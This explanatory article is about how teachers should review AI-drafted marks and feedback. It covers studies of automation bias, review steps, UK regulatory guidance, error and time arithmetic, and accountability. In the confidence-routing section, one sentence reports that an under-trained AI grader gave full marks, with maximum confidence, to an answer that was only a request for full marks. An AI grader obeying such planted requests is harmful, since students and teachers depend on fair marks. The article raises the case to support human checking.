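A teacher who accepted the 5 would be 3 marks out. The table shows how far out teachers were on average after their review.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average error left when teachers thought a colleague had marked it | Average error left when they thought an AI had marked it |
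|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers removed a little under half of the error when a harsh mark was labelled as coming from AI, and a little over half when it was labelled as a colleague's. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the researchers estimated that the remaining error was 0.30 marks, or 22%, larger under the AI label. When the mark was generous, the difference between the labels was too small to distinguish from chance.

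Most of the uncorrected error came from seeing a wrong mark, whoever teachers thought had given it. Those who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 marks out, even with the correct answers labelled in front of them. The error was somewhat larger when the mark was attributed to AI.

These averages don't show what share of teachers caught the error. An average of 1.58 could mean that about half the teachers corrected the mark fully and the rest left it alone, or that nearly everyone moved it halfway. The suggested 5 also may not account for all of the remaining gap. No group marked the same exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers might have given a weak script more than 2 anyway, out of kindness or to reward effort. The comparison between the labels is more reliable because both groups saw identical work.

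The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. Among older teachers, science and maths teachers and those less confident in their technological skills, it was small and could have been due to chance. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but the results give a school no reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be the best at checking AI drafts.

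Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers trust an AI more when it is harsh because they take severity as a sign of competence. Their analysis links the wider gap mainly to how able teachers thought the grader was, and also to how responsible they thought it was for its decisions. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Teachers rated the grader's ability and responsibility after they had given their mark, so they may have been justifying it. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader even in the harsh case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its greater ability.

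The task was easier than real marking because teachers reviewed only one exercise, with the answers already labelled and no time pressure. The survey typically took about seven minutes. Most errors in real drafts are harder to see than a mark of 5 beside four correct answers out of five. But teachers have more reason to care when marking a real student's work than when filling in a survey, and harder cases might prompt more independent judgement.

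### Judging first or seeing the AI's answer first

Researchers distinguish two ways a suggestion can distort a review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggested value or wording to influence later judgement, and a colleague's suggestion can also cause it.

A study from medicine shows how to measure them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. The researchers counted automation bias when someone's own estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the person's final estimate was wrong too. They measured anchoring by how far people moved towards the AI:

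anchoring = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 14 out of 20, the AI suggests 10, and the teacher settles on 13. The teacher has moved 1 mark towards the AI's suggestion and is still 3 marks away from it, so the result is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. The result would be 1 if the teacher adopted the 10 and 0 if the teacher stuck to 14.

A high score can reflect an improvement, such as a move from 14 to 13 when the essay really deserves 12. But automation bias covers only cases in which the person was right at first and ended up wrong. Both measures require the reviewer's own first judgement. A teacher who opens a script with the AI's mark already on it never forms one, and can't easily tell afterwards how much the mark influenced them.

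The order of review seems to matter in itself. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before deciding for themselves. The effect was particularly strong when doctors saw a language model's explanation first. Doctors' diagnoses differ from teachers' marking, but a teacher opening an AI draft is in much the same position as a doctor who reads a confident explanation before looking at the case.

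Two university studies looked at what happens when the marker judges first. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, a human marked exam scripts without seeing the AI's marks, and a later review compared the two and made 19 decisions. In eight, the AI was right and the human mark changed. In seven, the human overruled the AI. In three, the human mark changed for other reasons, and in one it stayed the same. The comparison therefore revealed similar numbers of human and AI mistakes. If the human had started from the AI's marks, some of the seven AI errors might have gone unnoticed.

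In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tried the same order in a machine learning course with 88 students. The 11 teaching assistants marked each answer first. For a random half of the answers, software then showed them an AI draft of the feedback, which they could use, edit or ignore. After seeing the draft, the assistants reported that they would have given a lower mark in 3.9% of cases, or about 55 answers. Several said the drafts helped them catch errors they had missed, and one called the draft "something like an attention check". The 3.9% may include cases in which the assistant was right the first time and changed their mind because of the draft.

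This process produced good feedback. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which assistants had seen a draft. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 62% of pairs and the unassisted one in 4%, and they found no comments of either kind that invented facts or gave away answers. The result is encouraging for review in general, but it applies only to assistants who had already worked through the answer themselves.

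Experiments of this kind with schoolteachers are scarce, and the Greek one didn't vary the order. Two registered trials would help fill the gap. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a trial in which schoolteachers grade short pieces with no AI grade, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and its reasons. Some of the AI grades are wrong, so the trial can measure how often teachers reject wrong grades and accept correct ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, plan to have teachers mark a real script with or without AI while the student's name varies. Both designs include a group that marks without any AI suggestion, which the Greek experiment lacked.

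### What makes checking worse

The most obvious problem is the number of drafts. Six rounds of comments for a class of thirty make 180 sets to check. That takes three hours at a minute each or half an hour at ten seconds each, but ten seconds isn't enough to read a student's paragraph and compare the comments with it.

Time pressure adds to this as a term goes on. In the machine learning course, assistants used the AI draft in 60% of the feedback they gave on the first homework and 78% on the second, but only 34% on the fourth. They also gave less feedback overall, with or without a draft. One assistant described no longer reading the drafts near the end of term, when the priority was to "get this done". The consequences were mild because assistants had to choose to use a draft, so a tired assistant sent nothing. With a tool that fills in the comment and offers an "accept" button, a tired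 teacher who stops reading the drafts sends them all unchecked.

Mahinpei and colleagues also found no sign that drafts reduced the time assistants spent on feedback. Assistants with a draft spent about 10 seconds more per answer at the feedback stage, partly because they gave feedback more often. One assistant said that proofreading a draft to check that it had identified a real mistake took longer. The instructors in Xavier and colleagues' study did save time. The comparison isn't fair, since feedback was optional in the machine learning course and the alternative to using a draft was often to write nothing. Even so, a school that expects AI to save a lot of time is also limiting, perhaps without noticing, how long teachers can spend checking each draft.

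Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Teachers are used to treating good writing as a sign of understanding, but AI drafts are well written whether or not they are right. The assistants particularly valued the wording because the drafts often expressed what they already wanted to tell the student. A teacher who has not yet formed a view may find the same wording just as persuasive. The strong effect of AI explanations on doctors suggests this, but none of these studies tested whether teachers are more likely to catch an error in clumsy prose than the same error in polished prose.

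A good record so far is probably the hardest of these to resist. Suppose a tool makes a false statement in 1% of its drafts. A teacher who carefully reads thirty of them has about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. After a few classes like that, careful reading feels like a waste of time, and on most days it is. But the next draft is as likely to be wrong as the first. Better models make fewer errors, which strengthens the temptation to stop reading carefully. This argument rests more on arithmetic than on classroom evidence, since the Greek experiment tested a single mark and couldn't show how trust builds over months.

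### Is it sensible to edit only some drafts?

The Tutoria paper defends what its teachers did, arguing that busy teachers can't realistically be expected to monitor everything an AI writes, and that they step in when a draft conflicts with their teaching aims or the needs of the class. The researchers call this selective mediation.

Teachers chose the longer, more explanatory drafts to edit. The assistants in the machine learning course likewise found drafts more useful when the answer contained mistakes, rating them 3.51 out of 5, compared with 2.85 when it had none. A comment that is ten words too long does a student little harm, and the teacher could spend the minute it takes to trim it on someone who is stuck. If a teacher has read a draft and it is right, changing it just to show that a human was involved would be pointless.

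But the defence is about editing, whereas review depends on reading. One teacher might read all thirty drafts in a batch and edit six, while another reads and edits only six before releasing all thirty. The logs would show that each edited a fifth of the drafts, although the first reviewed all thirty and the second reviewed only six.

In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes how a student thanked them for words the AI wrote. The teacher now looks at every grade before a student sees it, and argues that review can't mean "glancing at a score and clicking approve".

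Selective reading might be defensible for a 40-word comment on an answer that the teacher has just read and tagged, because the teacher has already done the most important part of the judgement and can correct a poor comment in the next lesson. It is much harder to defend when the AI has also judged the work, or when the text is going into a report that parents will keep. Selective reading also depends on faulty drafts looking different from sound ones. A teacher can easily see that a draft is long-winded, but may not notice a score that is three marks too low, or praise that the same essay would not have earned under another name.

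## How to review a draft before release

It is better to read the student's work before the AI draft, because a teacher who opens the draft first has to judge the essay with the AI's answer already in mind. Researchers have tested only some of the review steps, mostly in universities, so the reasons for the others are practical.

Suppose Amina, who is 13, has written an essay on why William won the Battle of Hastings. The AI draft reads: "You explain clearly how the march south tired Harold's army. You don't mention William's tactics, so add a paragraph on them. 11 out of 20."

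### Read and judge first

The reviewer reads the whole essay with the draft closed. This is the slowest step, but a reviewer who skips it can't tell what the draft has missed and can judge little more than whether it is clear and polite.

The reviewer then writes down a judgement before opening the draft. A provisional mark and a few words will do, such as "13, good on the march, tactics brief, no conclusion". Without that note, the reviewer has nothing to compare the AI's mark of 11 with.

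Before building FeedbackWriter, the tool used in the *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* trial, the researchers interviewed university teaching assistants, most of whom wanted to make their own judgement before reading any AI suggestions. The instructors of the machine learning course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied asked for the same order because they worried about over-reliance. If a school's tool shows the draft straight away, teachers can get much the same effect by reading the essays first, on paper or in another window.

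### Check the draft against the work

The reviewer now opens the draft and checks it one claim at a time. Amina does explain how the march tired Harold's army, so the first claim is right. The second is wrong, because her third paragraph describes how the Norman cavalry pretended to flee. A teacher who approved the draft without reading the essay would have told her to add something she had already written.

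Software can make checking a draft faster. FeedbackWriter links each suggestion to one item in the mark scheme and highlights the sentences in the essay that the suggestion relies on. Clicking on a comment scrolls the essay to those sentences. The tool can also help markers notice what they missed. Several assistants who talked through their marking for the researchers realised that they had overlooked a student's mistake or a passage that met a criterion. But the tool highlights only what the AI has found. If the AI missed Amina's paragraph on the retreat, the teacher will find it only by reading the essay.

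Next, the reviewer checks the draft against every criterion in the mark scheme, including those the draft doesn't mention. For example, Amina's mark scheme gives credit for a supported conclusion, but she hasn't written one and the draft doesn't mention that. Where the AI's mark differs from the teacher's note, the teacher rereads the essay, since either of them could be wrong. The reviewer also looks for mark-scheme phrases that would reveal a grade the teacher wants to hold back.

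Sometimes the mark scheme is the problem. Two of the FeedbackWriter assistants read "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" differently. One expected a full explanation of why the solution would work, and the other only expected the student to name a solution. The researchers and instructors rewrote many criteria before giving them to the AI. For example, they changed "Explain that farmers need water to produce" so that students could meet the criterion either by showing that farmers demand water or by analysing farmers as consumers of water. A teacher who keeps correcting drafts on the same criterion will probably save time by rewriting the criterion.

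The reviewer then adds what they know about the student. The AI has no information about Amina's last target, which was to write a conclusion, or her tendency to ignore the second half of a long comment. These omissions can be hard to notice when the draft sounds like her teacher. Markly, the Singaporean tool, imitates a teacher's own comments, and Ghazali told Tushara that for his students "it feels like I am talking directly to them".

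### Edit or reject, then approve

A small slip needs only an edit. But the advice in Amina's draft depends on the false claim, so deleting only the claim would still leave her with a pointless task. Her teacher changes the mark to 13 and writes instead: "You explain how the march tired Harold's army, and you describe the fake retreat. Now write a conclusion that says which mattered more." When most of a draft is wrong, starting again is often quicker than repairing it. The teacher can also ask the AI for another draft, but must check the new one from the beginning.

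After reading the final text, the reviewer approves it by name as a separate step. The student then knows whom to ask about a comment, and the reviewer has a reason to care whether it is right. To discourage over-reliance, FeedbackWriter leaves its comment boxes empty until an assistant inserts a suggestion or writes something, then posts the comments from the assistant's own account. In a trial, students revised their essays better with FeedbackWriter than with comments written without AI. The trial tested the tool as a whole, so nobody knows how much the empty boxes contributed.

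Finally, the school keeps the AI draft, the released text and, ideally, the teacher's first mark, for as long as its data rules allow. If Amina's parents question the 13, the teacher can explain where it came from. Over a term, the school can also compare these records to see which criteria the tool often misapplies and whether teachers' marks drift towards the AI's after they open the draft.

### NCFE's rules for assessors

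NCFE, a British awarding body best known for vocational qualifications, has made several of these steps compulsory. Its *Using AI with confidence* covers summative work that a school's or college's own staff mark. The questions and answers in NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* leave decisions about formative work to centres (the schools and colleges that run its qualifications). Centres don't need permission to mark with AI, but they have to tell NCFE when they do.

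Assessors must review every submission in full, as UK exam boards also require, and check the AI's output for factual accuracy, bias and fit with the assessment criteria. They remain accountable for the marks and feedback. The centre must train them and explain how to resolve disagreements with the AI's output, including whom to consult if they can't do so alone. For example, if an assessor thinks an assignment is a pass and the AI suggests a merit, the assessor might reread the evidence for the disputed criterion and, if still unsure, ask the centre's internal quality assurer, a colleague who checks other assessors' marking.

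NCFE also requires centres to regularly audit AI output for errors, bias and inconsistency. The audits probably matter more than individual checks for detecting bias, because a single draft can't reveal it. Learners must have a way to complain if they believe AI has led to an unfair result.

NCFE's rules have some gaps. They don't tell assessors to read the work before opening the AI's mark, so an assessor could follow every requirement and still start from that mark. NCFE recommends, but doesn't require, testing a tool before use and including a statement in the marking record showing how the assessor verified the output. A centre that wants to be able to prove a review took place should make the statement compulsory.

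For copyright reasons, centres also need NCFE's consent before they put its materials into an AI model, and this seems to include its mark schemes. An assessor who leaves the mark scheme out of the prompt to avoid asking will probably get worse drafts.

NCFE presents AI as a way to reduce workload, but acknowledges that reviewing everything in full "may reduce some of the time-saving benefits".

### How many errors get through

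A simple formula gives the number of serious errors that reach students:

released errors = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of drafts, p is the share that contain a serious error, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a teacher has 150 drafts, or five classes of thirty, and 8% contain a serious error. That makes 12 bad drafts. If the teacher catches half of them, the other six go out:

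150 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.5) = 6

The 8% and the 50% are illustrative. The value of p depends heavily on the tool and the task, and few schools can know their value of d.

A school could estimate d by planting errors. With staff's agreement, someone adds 20 faulty drafts to those awaiting review, counts how many the reviewers correct, and removes any they miss before release. If reviewers correct 14, the best estimate of d is 0.7, though with so few drafts the true figure could be from about 0.5 to 0.85. The estimate will probably be too high, because reviewers who expect planted errors will be more alert than usual.

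The formula also shows why a better model may not help as much as a school hopes. Suppose an upgrade halves p to 0.04, and the teacher is so impressed that they stop checking. Then d falls to zero, and 150 × 0.04 × 1 is still 6.

The formula doesn't include errors that reviewers introduce. For bias that is invisible in a single draft, d is close to zero however carefully the teacher reads.

### How much time a full review takes

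The table gives illustrative figures for a class set of 30 essays. Only the editing rate of 22% comes from a study, *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*.

| Minutes per essay | By hand | AI draft, essay read in full | AI draft, essay not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the essay | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Writing a comment | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the draft | 0 | 1 | 1 |
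| Editing (2 minutes for 22% of drafts) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Total for 30 essays | 240 | about 193 | about 43 |

With a full reading, the teacher saves about 47 minutes, or a fifth of the time. Skipping the reading saves another 150 minutes, for a total of about 197, or four-fifths of the time, but the rest of the review isn't worth doing without it.

The smaller saving falls to 17 minutes if checking a draft takes two minutes instead of one. It disappears if every draft needs a two-minute edit.

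Measured savings fit this pattern quite well. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, found that AI cut grading time by about 23% in two university maths courses where a person had to verify the AI's grading. *A RAG Enhanced Human in the Loop Framework* reports a 79% saving on 56 engineering lab reports, also at a university, from 392 minutes to 84, or from seven minutes per report to one and a half. It is hard to see how an instructor could read a whole lab report and check the AI's work on it in 90 seconds.

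Some other published time savings depend on assumptions about how long a review takes. *Edhivo* (2026) estimates that its university assessment platform saves over eight hours for 200 students, assuming that marking takes five minutes per student by hand and auditing the AI's marking takes two and a half. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) estimates savings of 40% to 80% for another university tool, but counts no human time for answers that the AI marks correctly with high confidence. Staff can't know which high-confidence marks are correct without checking them, so they either spend that time or let some errors through.

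The strongest measurements of time saved with AI in schools are for lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a randomised trial with 464 teachers in 108 schools. Teachers who used an AI planning tool called Aila spent 76% as long on planning as the comparison group, saving about 49 minutes a week. In an earlier trial with ChatGPT, teachers spent 69% as long as the comparison group. These results are a poor guide to marking, because teachers have to read the pupils' essays before they can check AI-drafted feedback on them.

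*AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a study in which half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said their workload had gone up.

More feedback may be a more realistic aim than shorter hours. Mahinpei and colleagues found no time saving, but assistants who saw a draft gave feedback on a larger share of answers, by about 11 percentage points. Software can also reduce rereading when students submit a revision. FeedbackWriter highlights what a student has changed since the first draft and puts the assistant's earlier comment beside each change, so a teacher who read the first version properly can concentrate on the changes.

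### Checking only a sample

A school could review only a tenth of the drafts and release the rest unread. In the example with 150 drafts and 12 serious errors, a random sample of 15 would contain about one error. Even if the teacher caught it, about 11 would go out, compared with six when the teacher reviewed every draft and caught half the errors.

A sample that size isn't very reliable for detecting a problem either. There is about a 27% chance that it would contain none of the 12 errors, and the school might then conclude that the tool was safe.

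Sampling works better as a check on the reviewers. If a colleague rereads 50 released comments and finds two with serious errors, about 4% of released comments probably have such errors, though the margin of error is wide. This share is p × (1 − d) in the formula, and the school can estimate it without knowing p or d. It can then look into how the two errors got past the first reviewer. NCFE's required audits could work this way, alongside a full review of each submission.

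### Sending uncertain drafts to a person

Some systems give each mark a confidence score, accept the marks above a threshold and send the rest to a teacher. For this to work, the scores have to be calibrated, so that marks with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking a model to state its confidence gave better calibration than comparing repeated answers. However, the confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, so a threshold that sounds strict might send very few answers to a teacher. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to test thresholds on answers that people have already marked and choose one that keeps errors in automatic grading below a set limit.

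*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on 180 short answers from a master's course in data mining. It found 12 large errors, meaning marks that differed from the teacher's by two or more.

| Confidence threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Large errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 1 |

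At the middle threshold, the teacher sees 16% of the answers and 75% of the large errors. At those rates, the teacher would mark about 24 of the 150 drafts, and three serious errors would get through instead of six. This is a good argument for the approach, because marking 24 answers carefully may well work better than skimming 150.

The result assumes that the teacher corrects every large error among the answers the system sends them, but the teacher sees the model's mark on each one and could be anchored by it. Another 24 of the automatically accepted marks were off by one mark. High confidence in a mark doesn't guarantee a good comment. Raikote and colleagues found that their trained marking model often wrote unreliable or invented feedback, so they used a different model to write comments, and the teacher still has to review those.

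The system also needed many teacher-marked answers to prepare it. When the researchers reused calibration settings from earlier years, the model was overconfident on the new exam, so they adapted and calibrated the system using 796 of that exam's 976 answers, all marked by a teacher. Including the 29 answers the system sent back, a teacher would have marked about 85% of the exam. In a larger course, the same preparation could serve more answers, but a teacher with one class of thirty has far too few answers to prepare the system this way.

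Confidence can also be badly wrong. A version with too little training gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was just a request for full marks. Even when the approach works well, people still have plenty of marking to do. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on three sets of short answers and could automate only 35% to 65% of the marking at the standard they expected of an expert.

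### Using a second AI to screen drafts

One AI can also check another's drafts. Qian and colleagues designed DeanLLM, originally called Dean of LLM Tutors, to do this before feedback reaches students. A second model scores each draft on 16 points, including the three kinds of false statement, and either approves it or prompts the first model for a new one.

The best checker overall was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on human labels. It matched human labels 80% of the time across all 16 points. Its 81% match on false statements overstates how well it did, because GPT-4.1 without the training also scored 81%, with agreement barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.12). The trained version reached a kappa of 0.36, and the human coders averaged 0.70. The people who labelled the drafts could consult other AI models' verdicts on false statements, which may have inflated the AI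 checkers' scores.

Most drafts contain no false statements, so a checker can agree with people most of the time by approving nearly everything. The 81% agreement rate therefore doesn't measure the share of errors the checker catches. The test used feedback on university computing assignments, and none of it went to students.

Screening can still be a useful extra step, because each bad draft it removes is one fewer for the teacher to catch. Qian and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard alongside regular human audits, not as a guarantee. However, teachers may read a screened draft less carefully, as they might after a model upgrade. A second model may also misread an essay in the same way as the first, and it has no more information about Amina.

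### Making reviewers give reasons

The last option is to keep the full review and try to make it more careful. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people judge AI suggestions better when they have to write down why they accept or reject them. The participants were 129 students in a US university data science course, and the suggestions were about their own writing.

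Each student got eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references. Half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to give a brief reason. Those who only clicked accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41%. Students who gave reasons also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for those who only clicked, a difference that could be due to chance.

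Requiring students to click on each suggestion separately seems to have achieved little by itself. Of the students who had to do this, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in another group who could accept the whole list at once. A school shouldn't expect much from adding an "I have checked this" box to its software.

Many of the reasons were weak. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the fake theory, 18 did so only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it, and just 14 mentioned that it might be false. The others might have accepted a fake theory that supported their argument.

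Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, 30 drafts would take 11 more minutes, nearly a quarter of the 47 minutes that a full review saves in the illustrative example. The benefit may have come from the extra time, since the experiment couldn't separate the effect of giving a reason from that of slowing down.

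Teachers know more about the work they mark than these students knew about research methods, so they may need the prompt less. They would also see far fewer flawed drafts. If only one draft in twelve contains a serious error, a teacher will mostly write reasons for approving good ones, and after a few weeks may start writing "fine" in every box.

A more specific question would be harder to answer without reading. Tao and colleagues suggest asking people what evidence they should look for before accepting a suggestion. When AI drafts feedback on an essay, the software could ask the teacher to select the sentence in the essay that supports the draft's main criticism. Amina's teacher would have looked for the supposedly missing paragraph on tactics and found it.

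## Who answers for released text and who owns the school's guidance

When Amina's teacher approves the comment on her Hastings essay, it becomes the teacher's comment, and "the AI wrote it" is no excuse if it is wrong. But the teacher probably didn't choose the tool and may have had little say in how much time there was to check its drafts. The head, the governing board and the supplier made those decisions, so they have to answer for part of the result too.

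### What the Department for Education expects in England

The Department for Education's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) allows teachers to mark work and give feedback with AI if they check that the output is accurate and appropriate. Final responsibility "always rests with them and their school or college". The October 2023 text of the department's policy paper, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), similarly holds the people who produce a document and their organisation responsible for its quality, whatever tools they use.

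Both versions name two parties without dividing the responsibility between them. A parent can fairly hold both to account for a false comment, but this shared responsibility is less useful to a head who wants to prevent another one, because the cause might be a careless teacher, a bad tool or an impossible workload.

The department's limits on marking also need some interpretation. In 2025 the department restricted AI marking to low-stakes work, the BBC reported. Its training videos for staff, *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), revised in May 2026, tell them not to use AI to make summative judgements or to predict students' attainment or progress. Staff should also be careful about using AI for references and reports that go to outside bodies, and should thoroughly review and adapt any draft.

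"Low-stakes" describes the consequences of a mark and "summative" describes its purpose, so the two limits don't always coincide. An end-of-unit spelling test is summative, but very little may depend on it. A cautious school would let AI suggest a mark only when little depends on it and the teacher isn't using it as a final judgement.

The department also advises caution because marking helps teachers understand their students. Even if thirty AI-drafted comments are all accurate, a teacher who approves them without reading the essays learns nothing about the class.

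The department last made substantive changes to the policy paper in August 2025, according to the tutoring company Third Space Learning's *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*. The 2026 changes came in the training materials and in legally non-binding product standards for suppliers.

### What each party controls

Olivia Raven, an assistant headteacher at Aylesbury High School, argues in the staff videos that teachers have always been responsible for what they put in front of students, even if they made it on "an old typewriter". This is convincing for a worksheet that a teacher chose to make, but less so for feedback from a marking tool, because other people have usually made many of the important choices.

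The department doesn't divide up responsibility as the table does. The division rests on who could have prevented each kind of problem.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher who approves the text | Whether to read the work; the final wording and mark | Errors that a careful reading would have caught |
| Head and senior leaders | Approved tools, training, time for review | Errors that staff had no fair chance to catch, and errors that recur across classes |
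| Governing board or trust (in the US, usually the district) | Policy, spending, scrutiny of leaders | Backing a tool without asking for evidence, or ignoring a known problem |
| Supplier | The model, the built-in instructions, testing and updates | Its claims about the tool, and faults that an update introduces |

The Massachusetts scoring failure shows why the last row matters. A teacher spotted the problem, but only the state's contractor could investigate it and rescore the essays.

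In the leadership part of *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), the department asks leaders to judge how well equipped their staff are to check AI output, which they need to do before anyone generates a draft. It warns that trainees and early career teachers may not yet have the subject knowledge to check it effectively. A new teacher's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard, and a head who relies on it should arrange for an experienced colleague to reread some of the released comments.

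Governors can't check comments themselves, but they can question the people who run the system. The National Governance Association's *AI in schools and trusts* (2026), a toolkit from the membership body for governors in England, leaves drafting a policy to leaders and expects boards to understand and evaluate it. Its suggested questions include how the school keeps a "human in the loop". A head can sincerely answer that teachers check everything, even if they don't. A board would learn more by asking how many drafts teachers rejected last term and how many planted errors they caught.

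The association wrote the toolkit with a contributor from Google for Education. It includes a Google pilot in which teachers using the company's Gemini model each saved ten hours a week. That is far more than the 49 minutes a week saved in the randomised trial of the lesson-planning tool Aila, so a board should want evidence from a source independent of the seller.

Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, suppliers should support their claims with robust evidence, test new versions before release and make sure the product performs consistently. They should also assess risks and have a formal complaints process for safety issues.

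These standards leave two gaps for AI-drafted feedback. The standard on logging prompts and responses applies to products that learners use, so it doesn't cover a marking tool that only teachers use. The complaints process is for safety problems, and a supplier may not consider a wrong mark on a history essay to be one. A school can close both gaps in its contract by requiring a log of drafts, notice of any change of model, and a named contact who will investigate wrong marks.

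### When a teacher is responsible but not in control

Suppose a head tells Amina's teacher that marking a class set should now take an hour because AI drafts the comments. In the illustrative figures for 30 essays, a full review took about 193 minutes. The teacher can either work about 133 minutes more, probably in the evening, or stop reading the essays. If an error then gets through, the school can point to a policy that told the teacher to check everything.

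There is a reasonable case for holding the teacher responsible anyway, provided the teacher had a realistic alternative, such as releasing fewer comments or marking by hand. Nobody forced the teacher to approve a comment on an unread essay, and if being busy were always an excuse, busy teachers would never have to read the essays. But a teacher who would get into trouble for choosing either alternative had very little choice.

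A school has to give teachers enough time to review before it can fairly hold them responsible. The simplest way to work out how much they need is to time a few teachers reviewing a real class set, including reading the essays. The school should do this before it promises anyone a time saving.

Teachers also need training, and the department wants them to have it before a school introduces AI tools. Third Space Learning reports that half of teachers say their school has no AI policy. General training on how AI works helps, but a teacher about to review history essays would probably learn more from checking ten real drafts from the school's own tool, some of them wrong, and discussing what colleagues missed.

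Teachers must be able to reject the tool itself as well as a single draft, but this can conflict with consistent marking. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback* (May 2026) requires everyone marking the same assessment to use AI consistently. That is sensible, because tools differ in how harshly they mark, but it makes opting out hard for any one marker. The London School of Economics' *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) takes no position on whether staff should use AI. A school could keep marking consistent by letting any teacher who finds a serious fault pause the tool for the whole team until someone has investigated.

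The department tells leaders that a school needs the copyright holder's permission before it puts a student's work through an AI marking tool, and a parent's or guardian's permission if the student is under 18. A teacher can't reasonably collect thirty permissions before each homework, so the school has to arrange them once. It could do this through the home-school agreement, where the department also wants schools to explain how they plan to use AI.

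Blaming individual teachers can also make the drafts less safe, because a teacher who is hiding an AI tool won't report that it gets marks wrong. The BBC reported that research by BCS, the professional body for computing, found some teachers who used AI were worried about telling their school. The National Governance Association says that where a school doesn't provide AI, staff may be tempted to use personal accounts.

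### Who owns the guidance

Published guidance is the policy or instructions that a school issues on how it uses AI. Its owner is the named person or body that approves it, keeps it current and answers questions about it. Leaders can use the department's audit workbook, *The Safe and Effective Use of AI in Education*, to check whether their school has a clear structure of roles and responsibilities for AI, but each school has to decide what that structure is.

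Schools have assigned responsibility for AI in different ways. The Harris Federation, a large group of academies, set up an AI governance council whose members included its directors of primary and secondary education, its head of cyber security and its director of compliance. According to Jonathan O'Donnell, the federation's AI lead, the council agreed its principles first, then the uses it would allow, and finally the tools it would approve. Aylesbury High School started with one person. When its leadership team asked who would take charge of AI, Raven recalls, "everybody looked away except for me". She researched the subject, trained staff while the school kept most AI tools blocked, and then consulted governors, staff, students and parents.

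A council brings in people who understand data protection and the curriculum, while one enthusiastic assistant head may not understand both. But a teacher who needs to know quickly whether a draft report can go out needs a specific person to ask, so a council that owns the guidance should also appoint someone to answer questions about it.

The guidance also needs an approval date and a review date, because the rules around it keep changing. In 2026, the department renamed and expanded its product standards in January and revised its training in May. A new edition of *Keeping children safe in education*, the statutory safeguarding guidance, took effect on 1 September. A school that approved its AI policy in June could have been using outdated safeguarding rules by the first week of the autumn term. A copy of the audit workbook that is still online refers leaders to the "product safety expectations",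 the name the department dropped in January.

Because an annual review won't catch every change that matters, the owner should also review the guidance after a serious error and whenever the supplier changes the model. An upgrade alone can change marks.

Schools can easily forget to withdraw old guidance. Abingdon School has built a chatbot that answers staff questions from the school's official policies and links to the relevant document. Chris Hack, the school's director of digital innovation, reports that more than 90% of users quickly found what they wanted, and that the others failed because the policies didn't contain the answer. A guidance owner could use those failed searches to find out what is missing. But if last year's marking policy stays among the chatbot's files, staff may keep getting the old rule, with a link that makes it look official. The owner has to remove the old version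 from the chatbot, the website and the staff handbook, and tell staff what has replaced it.

If nobody owns the school's guidance, contradictions in it can last for years. Suppose the staff handbook allows teachers to draft reports with AI, while a newer data policy forbids them to enter information about identifiable pupils. A teacher who follows the handbook breaks the data policy, and nobody has the authority to say which document applies.

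### When AI drafts the guidance

Schools can use AI to draft policies too. In one of the department's examples, a safeguarding lead gives an AI tool the school's policy, the latest statutory guidance and a recent audit, then asks it to find gaps and write a briefing for staff. Whoever shares the briefing is responsible for checking its accuracy.

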